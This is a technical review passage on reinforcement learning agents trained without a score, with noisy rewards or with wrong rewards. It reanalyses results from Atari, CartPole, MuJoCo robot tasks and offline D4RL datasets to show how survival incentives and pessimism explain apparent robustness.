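| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may be more useful than the score to researchers who want agents that behave like people. But 26 pairs support only a much weaker conclusion. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which is far too wide to rank the three measures by how strongly they correlate with reward.

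The pairs are not independent, either. Each combined figure is the average of the four single-environment correlations, weighted by the number of agents, so the study amounts to four samples of five or seven agents each. Matusch and colleagues say the separate correlations are not statistically significant. Those between input entropy and reward range from 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.98 in Minecraft.

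Much of the correlation also comes from the agent that does nothing, which earns no reward and sees hardly any screens. In Minecraft, the other four agents all earned a reward of between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, so the 0.98 correlation mostly reflects the difference between this agent and the others. The following are the Atari correlations for input entropy, recalculated from the published values with and without this agent.

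| Game | Reward, all agents | Reward, without the idle agent | Human similarity, all agents | Human similarity, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

These numbers are rough because each game has only six agents, but Breakout is the only game with any sign that agents that actually play score more when they see more varied screens.

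The correlations also depend on how the measures are defined. When Matusch and colleagues counted every transition instead of each distinct one, the correlation between information gain and reward changed from 0.49 to −0.44. When they used another standard measure of human similarity, the correlation between human similarity and reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26. The human recordings contain only about 250,000 frames per Atari game, compared with 100 million for each agent, so no agent's human similarity exceeded 0.035.

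The study's raw rewards are more directly relevant to how well agents play without the score. Unlike the original curiosity study, this study also trained agents on the score in the same games. The table gives the average reward per step over all of training.

| Game | Random | ICM, no score | RND, no score | PPO, score | ICM, with score | RND, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
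| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 | 1.738 | 1.099 |

In Breakout, the two agents trained without the score achieved 1.2 and 1.4 times the gain of PPO trained on it. ICM trained without the score achieved about half the gain of ICM trained with it. In Seaquest, the two agents' gains were 0.04 and −0.02 times PPO's. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO agent came from a different software library and the averages include early training. Even so, the same method, trained without the score, captured much of the available gain in Breakout and almost none in Seaquest.

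### Work since 2025

Some researchers still test score-free agents on Atari (Santana and colleagues, 2025), but the broadest recent comparison uses other environments. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on simulated experience. They grouped the objectives into curiosity, entropy (coverage) and competency, which includes empowerment and methods like DIAYN. They tested them on 25 simulated body-control tasks, a robot kitchen and Craftax Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools.

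An intrinsic reward determined what experience the agent collected. A separate policy then learned the task inside the model, using a predictor trained on the task's reward. Keller and colleagues call this "zero-shot" control. Because it uses the task's reward, it resembles VISR after VISR has been given the score, and differs from the curious Atari agents, whose policies never used the score.

Curiosity objectives performed best overall. In the body-control tasks, where the agent could read its joint positions directly, many objectives matched an agent trained on the task's reward. In Craftax, the agent had only images. Some of the game's achievements, such as waking up, can be earned on their own, but others, such as making a stone pickaxe, require several steps in the right order. After 5 million steps, the best objective reached 51% of the return of an agent trained on the game's reward,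 and many entropy and competency objectives were no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency objectives struggle with images because they depend on estimates of mutual information.

Belikov proposes changing the environment as well as the objective. His planned experiments include a world with limited resources, where an agent cannot keep up a comfortable routine indefinitely. This would prevent agents from surviving by idling, as they did in Enduro and Seaquest.

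## What the noisy-reward experiments measured

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) corrupted the game score and found that agents trained on the corrupted score still played several Atari games far better than chance. The agents could learn both from the score information that remained and from the noise itself, which rewarded them for staying alive.

### How Wang, Liu and Li corrupted the reward

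Wang and colleagues describe noise with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of the agent seeing reward k when the true reward is j. In a game with two possible rewards and a noise rate of 0.2, the agent sees the true reward with probability 0.8 and the other one with probability 0.2. The reward it sees is drawn anew at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the true reward. The researchers were thinking of noise from faulty sensors, inconsistent human teachers and deliberate tampering.

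The noisy-reward experiments used PPO agents trained on Air Raid, Alien, Carnival, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Pong and Seaquest, with three runs per setting. Training lasted 50 million steps, or 30 million for Pong. The experiments used clipped scores, OpenAI's Baselines library and the same screen preparation as DeepMind's DQN, so an episode probably ended whenever the agent lost a life.

The experiments used both symmetric and asymmetric noise. Symmetric noise swaps the lowest reward with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. In one asymmetric version, each reward can turn into only one other, chosen at random, and in another it can turn into any of the others with random probabilities.

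Most steps in an Atari game earn nothing, so the noise's effect on a reward of zero matters a great deal. According to the paper's appendix, every game except Pong had just two rewards, 0 and 1. In those games, symmetric noise is therefore as likely to change a given 0 to a 1 as a given 1 to a 0. The example commands for Phoenix in the study's code release, *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, also select symmetric noise.

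The paper mainly proposes a correction called the surrogate reward. If the noise rate is e, the correction replaces an observed 1 with (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and an observed 0 with −e/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.3 these are 1.75 and −0.75. A true 1 then averages 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, so the corrected reward equals the true reward on average, though it varies more from step to step. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a simpler method than PPO, still finds the best policy with this reward. Their upper bound on the experience required is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², a factor of 6.25 at e = 0.3. At e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. In the Atari games, they gave the correction the true noise rates.

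### Scores on five games

The paper gives average scores for five of the seven games. The table lists the scores of agents trained on symmetric noise without the correction, alongside random scores from Aitchison and colleagues' 57-game table, which omits Carnival. The paper shows results for agents trained on the true reward only as learning curves, so the last column gives the scores of corrected agents at a noise rate of 0.1. Their reward equals the true reward on average and is only slightly noisy.

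| Game | Random | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 0.9 | Corrected, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 1,815 | 543 | 485 | 541 | 1,741 |
| Carnival | – | 1,239 | 920 | 380 | 6 | 3,630 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 1,709 | 1,110 | 492 | 535 | 2,547 |
| Phoenix | 761 | 4,609 | 2,600 | 127 | 1,411 | 7,586 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 849 | 728 | 0 | 589 | 1,611 |

At a noise rate of 0.3, the uncorrected agents scored between 2.4 times (Alien) and 10.6 times (Seaquest) as much as random play. Their gain over random play was 21% of the corrected agents' gain (last column) in Alien, 27% in Phoenix, 36% in Ms. Pac-Man and 43% in Seaquest. Even at the milder rate of 0.1, it was only 51% to 63% in Phoenix, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, though it was 105% in Alien.

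The abstract reports that the correction improved PPO's average score by 67.5% at a noise rate of 0.1 and 46.7% at 0.3. Both figures are based on averages of raw scores, so games with large point values dominate them. Phoenix and Carnival account for 78% of the improvement at 0.1. The correction slightly lowered the score in Alien at 0.1, and it lowered the score in Seaquest from 728 to 409 at 0.3.

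### Why flipped rewards pay the agent to survive

What the noise teaches an agent depends on the average reward it sees. The following derivation is this reference's own, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss survival. Let r be the true reward, 0 or 1. If r is 0, the agent sees a 1 with probability e, so the average observed reward is e. If r is 1, the agent sees a 1 with probability 1 − e. One formula covers both cases:

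average observed reward = e + (1 − 2e)r

The first term is a survival reward. The second is the true reward multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the noise increases and becomes negative above e = 0.5. The table applies the formula to a game in which the agent scores on 5% of steps.

| Noise rate | Survival reward per step | Reward for scoring | Average per step from scoring | Observed 1s that are false |
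|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.8 | +0.04 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.02 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.04 | 99% |

At a noise rate of only 0.3, nearly nine in ten of the 1s the agent sees are false, because there are so many zeros to flip. The agent gets 15 times as much reward from staying alive as from scoring.

A survival reward of this size should make the agent cautious. Suppose the agent scores on 5% of steps for as long as it survives, and can score one extra time by risking death. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 0.05/0.01 = 5 under the true reward, so an extra score worth 1 justifies a risk of up to 20%. At a noise rate of 0.3, its future is worth (0.3 + 0.02)/0.01 = 32 and the extra score only 0.4, so the agent should accept a risk of at most 1.25%.

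Subtracting the noise rate e from the observed reward and dividing by 1 − 2e gives exactly the surrogate reward. The subtraction removes the survival reward. When e is below 0.5, the division is by a positive number, so it doesn't change which policy is best, although it can affect how quickly a network learns. At those noise rates, the difference between corrected and uncorrected agents therefore largely reflects whether they were trained with a survival reward.

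That reward is large compared with those in earlier experiments. Relative to a scoring event, it is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 per step at a noise rate of 0.1 and 0.75 at 0.3. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately added a bonus to the score, they settled on 0.01.

At a noise rate of 0.1, Carnival showed the largest proportional loss among the five games, with the uncorrected agent scoring 1,239 and the corrected one 3,630. Carnival is a shooting gallery that ends when the player runs out of bullets, so firing earns points but brings the end closer.

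### Noise rates above one half

At a noise rate of 0.7, the average observed reward is 0.7 − 0.4r, so the agent is rewarded for surviving and penalized for scoring. An agent that can survive without scoring should therefore score lower than random play. That happened in Seaquest, where the average score was 0, and in Phoenix, where it was 127 against 761 for random play. Both are shooting games in which the player can dodge without firing. An agent that Brown and colleagues rewarded only for surviving also scored almost nothing in Seaquest.

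In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, the scores stayed above random play, at 485 and 492. The player in these maze games collects items by running along the corridors, and must keep running to escape its pursuers. Each item reduces the agent's reward by 0.4, but the agent receives 0.7 for surviving one more step. Collecting an item therefore increases its total reward if doing so helps it survive even one extra step. The formula accounts for all four results.

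This explanation fits less well at a noise rate of 0.9, where the penalty for scoring rises to 0.8. The penalty is larger relative to the survival reward than it was at 0.7, so scores should fall further. In Carnival the average score did fall, from 380 to 6, as expected if the agent had learned to save its bullets. But the average rose from 127 to 1,411 in Phoenix and from 0 to 589 in Seaquest, and it rose slightly in the two maze games.

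One possible reason is that the noise is less erratic at 0.9. At a noise rate of e, the variance of a random flip is e(1 − e), which is 0.21 at 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9. The steadier reward may help an agent learn to survive longer and so score more points incidentally. This is a guess, and with three runs per setting, chance could also explain much of the result. The Seaquest figure may also be a misprint. The paper gives 588.8 as both the Seaquest score and the average over the five games, but the five scores average 616. If the printed average is right, the Seaquest score should be 451.

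The results at a noise rate of 0.9 fit the appendix's two-reward description, in which noise also flips zeros, better than they fit noise that only reverses the reward's sign. Wang and colleagues clipped rewards to −1, 0 and 1, and sign-reversing noise would leave every 0 unchanged. The average observed reward would then be (1 − 2e)r, where e is the noise rate and r is the clipped reward. At a noise rate of 0.9, an agent would lose 0.8 for each scoring event and get nothing for staying alive, so it should do worse than random play in every game. The agents beat random play in all four games for which a random score is available.

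Pairs of noise rates that add up to 1 also provide a rough control. At 0.3 and 0.7, the noise is equally erratic and scoring changes the average reward by the same amount, 0.4, but in opposite directions. In Phoenix, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the agent did much better at 0.3, so some of its skill at that noise rate probably came from the points. In Alien, it scored 543 at 0.3 and 485 at 0.7. Since the agent did hardly better when points were rewarded on average than when they were penalized, its advantage over random play at 0.3 is weak evidence that it learned from the points at all.

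A noise rate of 0.7 isn't a true no-reward control, because it penalizes the agent for scoring instead of ignoring the score, and it also makes the survival reward larger. A rate of 0.5 would have been one, because every step would have given a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whether or not the agent scored. The published tables don't include that rate.

### Pong

Pong has three rewards: −1 for losing a point, +1 for winning one and 0 otherwise. Mirror-image noise swaps −1 and +1 and leaves 0 as it is. The average observed reward is

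(1 − e)r + e(−r) = (1 − 2e)r

so there is no survival reward. Below a noise rate of 0.5, the best policy is the same as without noise, and above it the best policy is to lose.

The same noise rate is therefore much milder in Pong than in Phoenix. A false reward can occur in Pong only when someone wins a point, which happens at most 41 times in a match. At a noise rate of 0.3, 30% of the non-zero rewards are false, compared with 89% in the example above. An agent that copes with this noise in Pong has learned from the true reward, which the Phoenix agent may not have done.

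Wang and colleagues plotted PPO's progress in Pong at noise rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported that the corrected agents did consistently well. They left Pong out of their table of scores, so the five-game averages cover only games where the noise creates a survival reward.

Asymmetric noise can also add a survival reward to Pong. At the same noise rate, the agent is rewarded for prolonging the match if the random choice turns some zeros into +1, but has a reason to finish quickly if it turns them into −1.

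### CartPole

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart strays too far or 200 steps have passed. The true reward is +1 at every step, which makes it a survival reward, so it can't be informative in the sense used here.

The noise flips each +1 reward to −1 with probability e, so the average reward per step is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. This is positive when e is below 0.5 and negative when e is above it. Agents should therefore learn to balance the pole when e is 0.3 and to drop it when e is 0.7.

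Wang and colleagues tested five algorithms. Q-learning, SARSA and DQN estimate the value of each action, and dueling DQN is a variant of DQN with a different network. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries many policies and concentrates its search around the best ones. The table gives the average number of steps each agent kept the pole up. In the "averaged" column, each reward is replaced with the mean of the rewards observed so far in similar situations. In the last column, the correction uses noise rates the agent estimated itself.

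| Algorithm | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 0.7, averaged | Noise 0.7, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 172.1 |
| CEM | 98.1 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 83.0 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 189.3 |
| Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 168.6 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 191.3 |

At a noise rate of 0.3, four of the five algorithms kept the pole up for more than 130 steps, while the fifth, CEM, failed. At 0.7, three of the four successful algorithms dropped it within 18 steps. The results follow the sign of the average reward for every algorithm but CEM. To do well at 0.3, an agent only has to learn that keeping the pole up is better than dropping it, which is far less than it would need to know to score points in most Atari games.

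The correction's success at a noise rate of 0.7 is puzzling. To estimate the noise rate, the agent first guesses the true reward of each action in each situation by majority vote. At that rate, most observed rewards are −1, so the agent should conclude that the true reward is −1 and the noise rate is 0.3. The observed rewards fit this explanation as well as the correct one. Yet the paper's plots show the estimates converging on the correct rates even at 0.9. The agents must have had extra information, perhaps that a true reward in CartPole is never −1. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how the reward was corrupted.

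### Averaging, clipping and exploration

Apart from the survival reward, an agent might do well despite noise because random errors average out with enough experience. Suppose one action always scores and another never does. At a noise rate of 0.3, their average observed rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. After 100 tries of each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21/100) ≈ 0.065, so the gap of 0.4 is about six standard errors.

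The problem is harder for PPO because it judges an action by the rewards of many later steps, which are also noisy. With γ = 0.99, the noise in a full return has about 50 times the variance of the noise in one reward, so the agent needs about 50 times as many tries to detect the same gap equally reliably. That is 5,000 tries of each action, which is few compared with the 50 million steps of training. Averaging is therefore a plausible reason why scores were better at 0.3 than at 0.7. It is a form of real robustness, since the agent is learning from the true reward.

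*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats corrupt rewards mainly as a source of variance. But averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. In CartPole, averaging the observed rewards improved most scores slightly at a noise rate of 0.3 and did almost nothing at 0.7, where the average had the wrong sign. Averaging also can't remove the survival reward in the Atari games.

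Clipping probably also limits the damage from false rewards. Clipped rewards are 0 or 1, so a false reward is never off by more than 1. PPO's clipping also makes it harder for a chance run of false rewards to change the policy drastically at once. Every Atari agent in the study used both kinds of clipping, so it is impossible to tell how much either contributed.

Wang and colleagues also found that some corrected agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. They conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias encourages exploration. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested deliberately adding noise to the reward or the policy in PPO and two similar algorithms, and reported large improvements from policy noise where rewards are sparse. Exploration could explain why the uncorrected Alien agent did so well at a noise rate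 of 0.1. It can't be the main effect in the five games, because every uncorrected score dropped as the noise rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

### How reliable are three runs?

Comparing the corrected agents across noise rates helps check how much the results depend on chance. On a step without points, the variance of the corrected reward is e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², which is about 0.14 at noise rates of both 0.1 and 0.9, and about 1.3 at both 0.3 and 0.7. If the noise behaves as described, the two rates in each pair should produce similar scores. The five-game averages were close, at 3,423 and 3,429 for the first pair and 1,731 and 1,951 for the second, although scores in individual games differed more.

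The asymmetric runs don't fit this pattern. In one of them, a 0 became a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 1 became a 0 with probability 0.3. The variance of the corrected reward is then 0.25 on a step without points, so the average should lie between 1,731 and 3,423, but it was 927.

In Phoenix, the uncorrected agent scored 251 with this noise but 2,600 with stronger noise, when both probabilities were 0.3. Reversing both rewards, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, gave a similarly low corrected average of 792. Either the asymmetric runs were unusually unlucky or they differed from the symmetric ones in some way the paper does not describe, so they are poor evidence for any claim about noise tolerance.

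### The distributional reward critic

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, tested a newer correction on CartPole, Pendulum (where the agent swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there) and four simulated robot tasks. They used no Atari games and did not train a control on a constant reward. However, they ran each setting with this kind of noise 50 times, and some of their tasks have fixed-length episodes, where a survival reward can't help.

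Their noise divides the range of possible rewards into n equal intervals. With probability ω, a reward moves from its own interval to another one chosen at random. If every other interval is equally likely and m is the middle of the range, the average observed reward is approximately

(1 − ωn/(n − 1))r + mωn/(n − 1)

With two rewards, 0 and 1, this reduces to the formula for the Atari games. With more intervals, the effect of the true reward stays positive at higher noise rates. It changes sign at ω = 0.5 for two intervals and at about 0.94 for 16. Learning at a noise rate of 0.7 is therefore much less surprising in these tasks than it would be in Phoenix.

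The distributional reward critic is a network that tries to undo the noise.

1. It looks at the situation before the action, the action and the situation after it, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval.
2. Training penalises it more heavily when its best guess is many intervals away from the observed reward. This keeps it from neglecting rare rewards.
3. The algorithm takes the interval that the critic considers most likely and moves the observed reward into it before passing it to PPO.

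This method works as long as the true interval remains the most common one. Unlike the surrogate reward, it can learn from similar situations what the reward should have been. The basic version must be given the number of intervals and the reward range. A general version trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and chooses between them by comparing their training errors.

Each version scored within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings of the robot tasks. The scores of uncorrected PPO are more informative about survival. The table averages them over the three values of n that Chen and colleagues tested. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for the full number of steps.

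| Task | Ends on a fall | No noise | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | yes | 2,123 | 2,724 | 2,563 | 2,015 | 1,451 |
| Walker2d | yes | 2,222 | 2,041 | 1,934 | 1,402 | 979 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 2,621 | 2,483 | 1,723 | 868 | 56 |
| Reacher | no | −4.9 | −17 | −31 | −48 | −72 |

Between ω = 0.1 and 0.7, PPO lost about half its score in Hopper and Walker2d but 98% of it in HalfCheetah. Testing only the first two tasks could therefore overstate how well PPO tolerates noise. A survival bonus may explain the difference. The standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d give 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores about 1,000, roughly what PPO scored in Walker2d at the highest noise rate. HalfCheetah has no such bonus. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it,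 because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Survival doesn't explain all of these results. PPO scored higher in Hopper at ω = 0.1 than without noise, which Chen and colleagues attribute to better exploration. Noise that averages to zero, and so adds no survival reward, raised the Hopper score by about the same amount. PPO's score without noise may also be low by chance, since the other two methods they tried on clean rewards both scored about 2,700.

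HalfCheetah is the best test of whether a correction recovers the true reward, because the agent can't score there just by surviving. With 16 intervals and ω = 0.7, PPO scored 165 on its own, 2,250 with the basic critic, and 2,054 with the general critic, compared with 2,621 without noise. With only six intervals, PPO scored −3 with the basic critic and 540 with the general one. With fewer intervals, the misplaced rewards are more concentrated, and a wrong interval can become more common than the true one.

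Chen and colleagues also tested the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues, giving it the exact noise probabilities. It helped in Hopper at the higher noise rates but did worse than plain PPO in Walker2d at every noise rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that its performance suffers because it ignores the agent's situation and its scaling factor is hard to choose. Removing a helpful survival reward may also have contributed to the poor results in Walker2d.

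Their CartPole experiments used a limit of 500 steps and noise rates up to 0.4. DQN's score fell from 394 steps at a noise rate of 0.1 to 252 at 0.4, while the critic's fell from 455 to 332. The surrogate reward with estimated noise rates scored 340 at 0.1, which was worse than uncorrected DQN, and 252 at 0.4, which was the same. All of these noise rates are below 0.5, so the average reward still favors keeping the pole up.

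## Zero, random and inverted rewards on other benchmarks

The noise experiments on Atari did not include a run with a reward unrelated to the score. Other researchers have tried such runs on simulated robots and language models. Their agents often still did well, because they could draw on recorded behaviour or earlier training.

### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, without playing during training. Each step contains a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed.

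The recordings leave out many actions, and an algorithm can easily overestimate their value. Since the agent can't try them, nothing corrects the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they treat anything outside the data as bad. A simple one called PEVI subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in a given situation. An action that appears once gets ten times the penalty of one that appears 100 times.

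These penalties remain when every reward is zero, so the agent then does best by staying in states that the recorded data covers well for the rest of the episode. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) calls this incentive a "survival instinct". Unlike the effect of a survival reward, it doesn't require positive rewards.

A grid world with lava and a key, which is the goal, illustrates this. Recordings that touch the lava stop there, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. PEVI assigns the lowest possible value to recordings that stop early, so it favours the longest ones, which reach the key. It solved the task with zero, random and negated rewards. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, failed.

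### Wrong rewards on 15 robot datasets

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using three simulated robots with five datasets each. The random, medium and expert datasets come from agents of increasing skill. Medium-expert combines the medium and expert data, and medium-replay contains varied play from an agent that was still learning.

They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The negated reward still contains information about the task, so it isn't a no-reward control, but it should mislead the agent. The table gives scores for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, averaged over ten runs. Random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

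| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
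| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
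| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

With zero rewards, ATAC beat behaviour cloning by more than five points on six datasets, all from Hopper or Walker2d. A fall ends the episode in both tasks, so longer recordings tend to be better. In the Hopper medium dataset, the score is almost proportional to the length of the recording. The recorded robot stayed up for 457 steps on average, while the agent trained with zero rewards stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000.

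Before training agents on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also helped them by deleting the steps in which Hopper or Walker2d falls. Otherwise, the agents would have treated lying on the ground as safe because it was well covered in the data. With the falls gone, pessimism makes the agent avoid falling, so the deletion gives it information about the task that the reward does not. The deletion also makes the comparison with the true reward uneven. On the Hopper random dataset, ATAC scored 5.6 with true rewards and the full data but 18.8 with true rewards and the falls deleted, which is close to its 22.6 with zero rewards.

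The true score also had a small effect on the choice of agents, because the researchers tried up to four ATAC settings for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score.

They also tested PSPI, which is also strongly pessimistic; the popular algorithms IQL and CQL; and the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a target return. The results for the Walker2d medium dataset show why the deletion matters.

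| Algorithm | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

CQL appears to depend heavily on the reward, but it failed just as badly with true rewards once the falls were gone. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training becomes unstable without end-of-episode signals. The Decision Transformer's performance hardly changed with the reward, perhaps because the method doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

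Another experiment used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The researchers added an end-of-episode signal when the arm reached its goal, and the algorithms treated the goal as a place where the agent could stay forever. They acknowledge that the original tasks, which have no such signal, generally wouldn't produce the same effect. In the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of tests with true rewards, 88% with zeros, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 58%. In the drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded in 72% of tests with true rewards and 35% with zeros, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 88%.

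### When the theorem applies

Li and colleagues prove that an offline agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from wrong rewards under three main conditions and some technical ones.

- The data include the situations and actions that an optimal policy would encounter.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a "positive bias": any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

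The policy's shortfall, and its chance of leaving the data, then shrink as pessimism and the amount of data increase. This result depends mostly on the third condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Expert recordings can satisfy that condition, because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Datasets in which longer recordings are better can also satisfy it.

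To estimate the bias of a real dataset, the researchers train an agent on each of the three wrong rewards and take the lowest true score, J. If J* is the best achievable score, the estimated bias is J*/(J* − J), or infinite if J is at least J*. With J* set to 100, the estimate from ATAC's scores is about 12 for the Hopper medium dataset and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert.

### Where wrong rewards did harm

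HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 to between 41 and 46.4, well below behaviour cloning. The dataset contains both mediocre and expert running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either.

The medium-replay datasets caused a similar problem. In Hopper, the score fell from 101.5 to 65.7 with zero rewards and to 48.1 with negated rewards. An agent trained on varied data can stay within the recordings in many ways, including bad ones. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data, which researchers usually prefer, can be a disadvantage when the reward is unreliable.

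In offline reinforcement learning, the share of the gain reached without reward can be misleadingly high. On the HalfCheetah medium dataset, ATAC scores 43.1 with zero rewards and 51.2 with the true rewards, a share of 0.84. But behaviour cloning scores 42.2, and zero-reward training achieves only a tenth of ATAC's gain over that. Behaviour cloning is therefore a more useful baseline than random play here.

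Li and colleagues tested no Atari data or other image-based datasets, which they suggest for future work. Recordings of an Atari agent's whole training run might resemble the medium-replay datasets, where wrong rewards did harm, but that is a guess.

### Screening datasets with uninformative rewards

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) is about learning rewards from human comparisons of recorded clips. Testing such a method requires datasets on which the reward matters. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already looked for tasks that an agent couldn't learn when every reward was set to zero or another constant.

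They screened 17 D4RL tasks with an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). For each task, they trained it on the true rewards, on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, and on zeros, with three runs each. The loss from removing the reward is

(true − best alternative) / (true − worst alternative)

where the alternatives are the constant-reward, zero-reward and random-play scores, and a negative loss counts as zero. If random play is the worst of them, this is one minus the share of the gain reached by the better control. A task was supposed to pass if the loss exceeded 20%.

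| Task | True | Constant | Zero | Random play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 11.4% |
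| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |

Twelve of the 17 tasks failed the screen: all five Hopper datasets, the other four HalfCheetah datasets, a ring-road traffic task, and two of the three robot-kitchen tasks. The first four tasks in the table and the third kitchen task passed. HalfCheetah random is borderline because its unrounded loss is just under 20%. The kitchen results are also doubtful. In one kitchen task that failed, the constant reward did better than the true one, which should give a loss of zero, but the paper lists 16.7%.

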